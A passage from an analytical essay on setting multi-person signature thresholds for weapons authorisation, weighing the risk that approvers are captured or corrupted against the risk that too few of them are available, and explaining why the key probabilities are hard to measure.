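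Moving one of the three seats to another institution works better. With only two seats exposed to the event, five signatures are again the best choice, and the expected harm is about a quarter of the harm with three exposed seats and six signatures. But if the chance of capture is 10 per cent, six signatures are best whether two or three seats are exposed. A government that thinks its executive might well be captured should require six signatures at home, and probably add approvers from elsewhere to reduce blockages.

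### Inputs that nobody can measure

A government can measure q in peacetime by calling its approvers at random hours and counting how many sign a harmless message in time. A hundred drills would show whether q was nearer 5 per cent or 20, and whether approvers tend to be missing at the same time, for instance on public holidays. They would not show what q would be in a war in which an enemy is trying to kill the approvers.

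Nobody can measure p for a plot that hasn't happened. Corrupt officials hide their corruption, and an honest one may give way later when someone threatens his children. Even with a perfect test of present loyalty, investigators would have to examine 149 randomly chosen officials of the same kind, and find all of them loyal, to be 95 per cent confident that p was below 2 per cent. That is impossible for an office such as chief justice, which has too few comparable holders in any country.

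The chance of a shared event is even harder to estimate. A panel that has gone 20 years without being captured might face a yearly risk of one in ten thousand or one in ten, since even at one in ten it would have a 12 per cent chance of lasting that long. Auditors can list the software, offices and patrons that approvers have in common, but they can't get probabilities from the list.

K combines two unknowns with a value judgment. Failed plots often leave no trace, and the number of attempts depends on the threshold, since a plotter who needs six allies may never start. The value judgment is how much worse it is to lose a democracy than to lose a province. Officials can at least publish the ratio they assumed, so that a legislature can debate it before anyone builds the threshold into the weapons.
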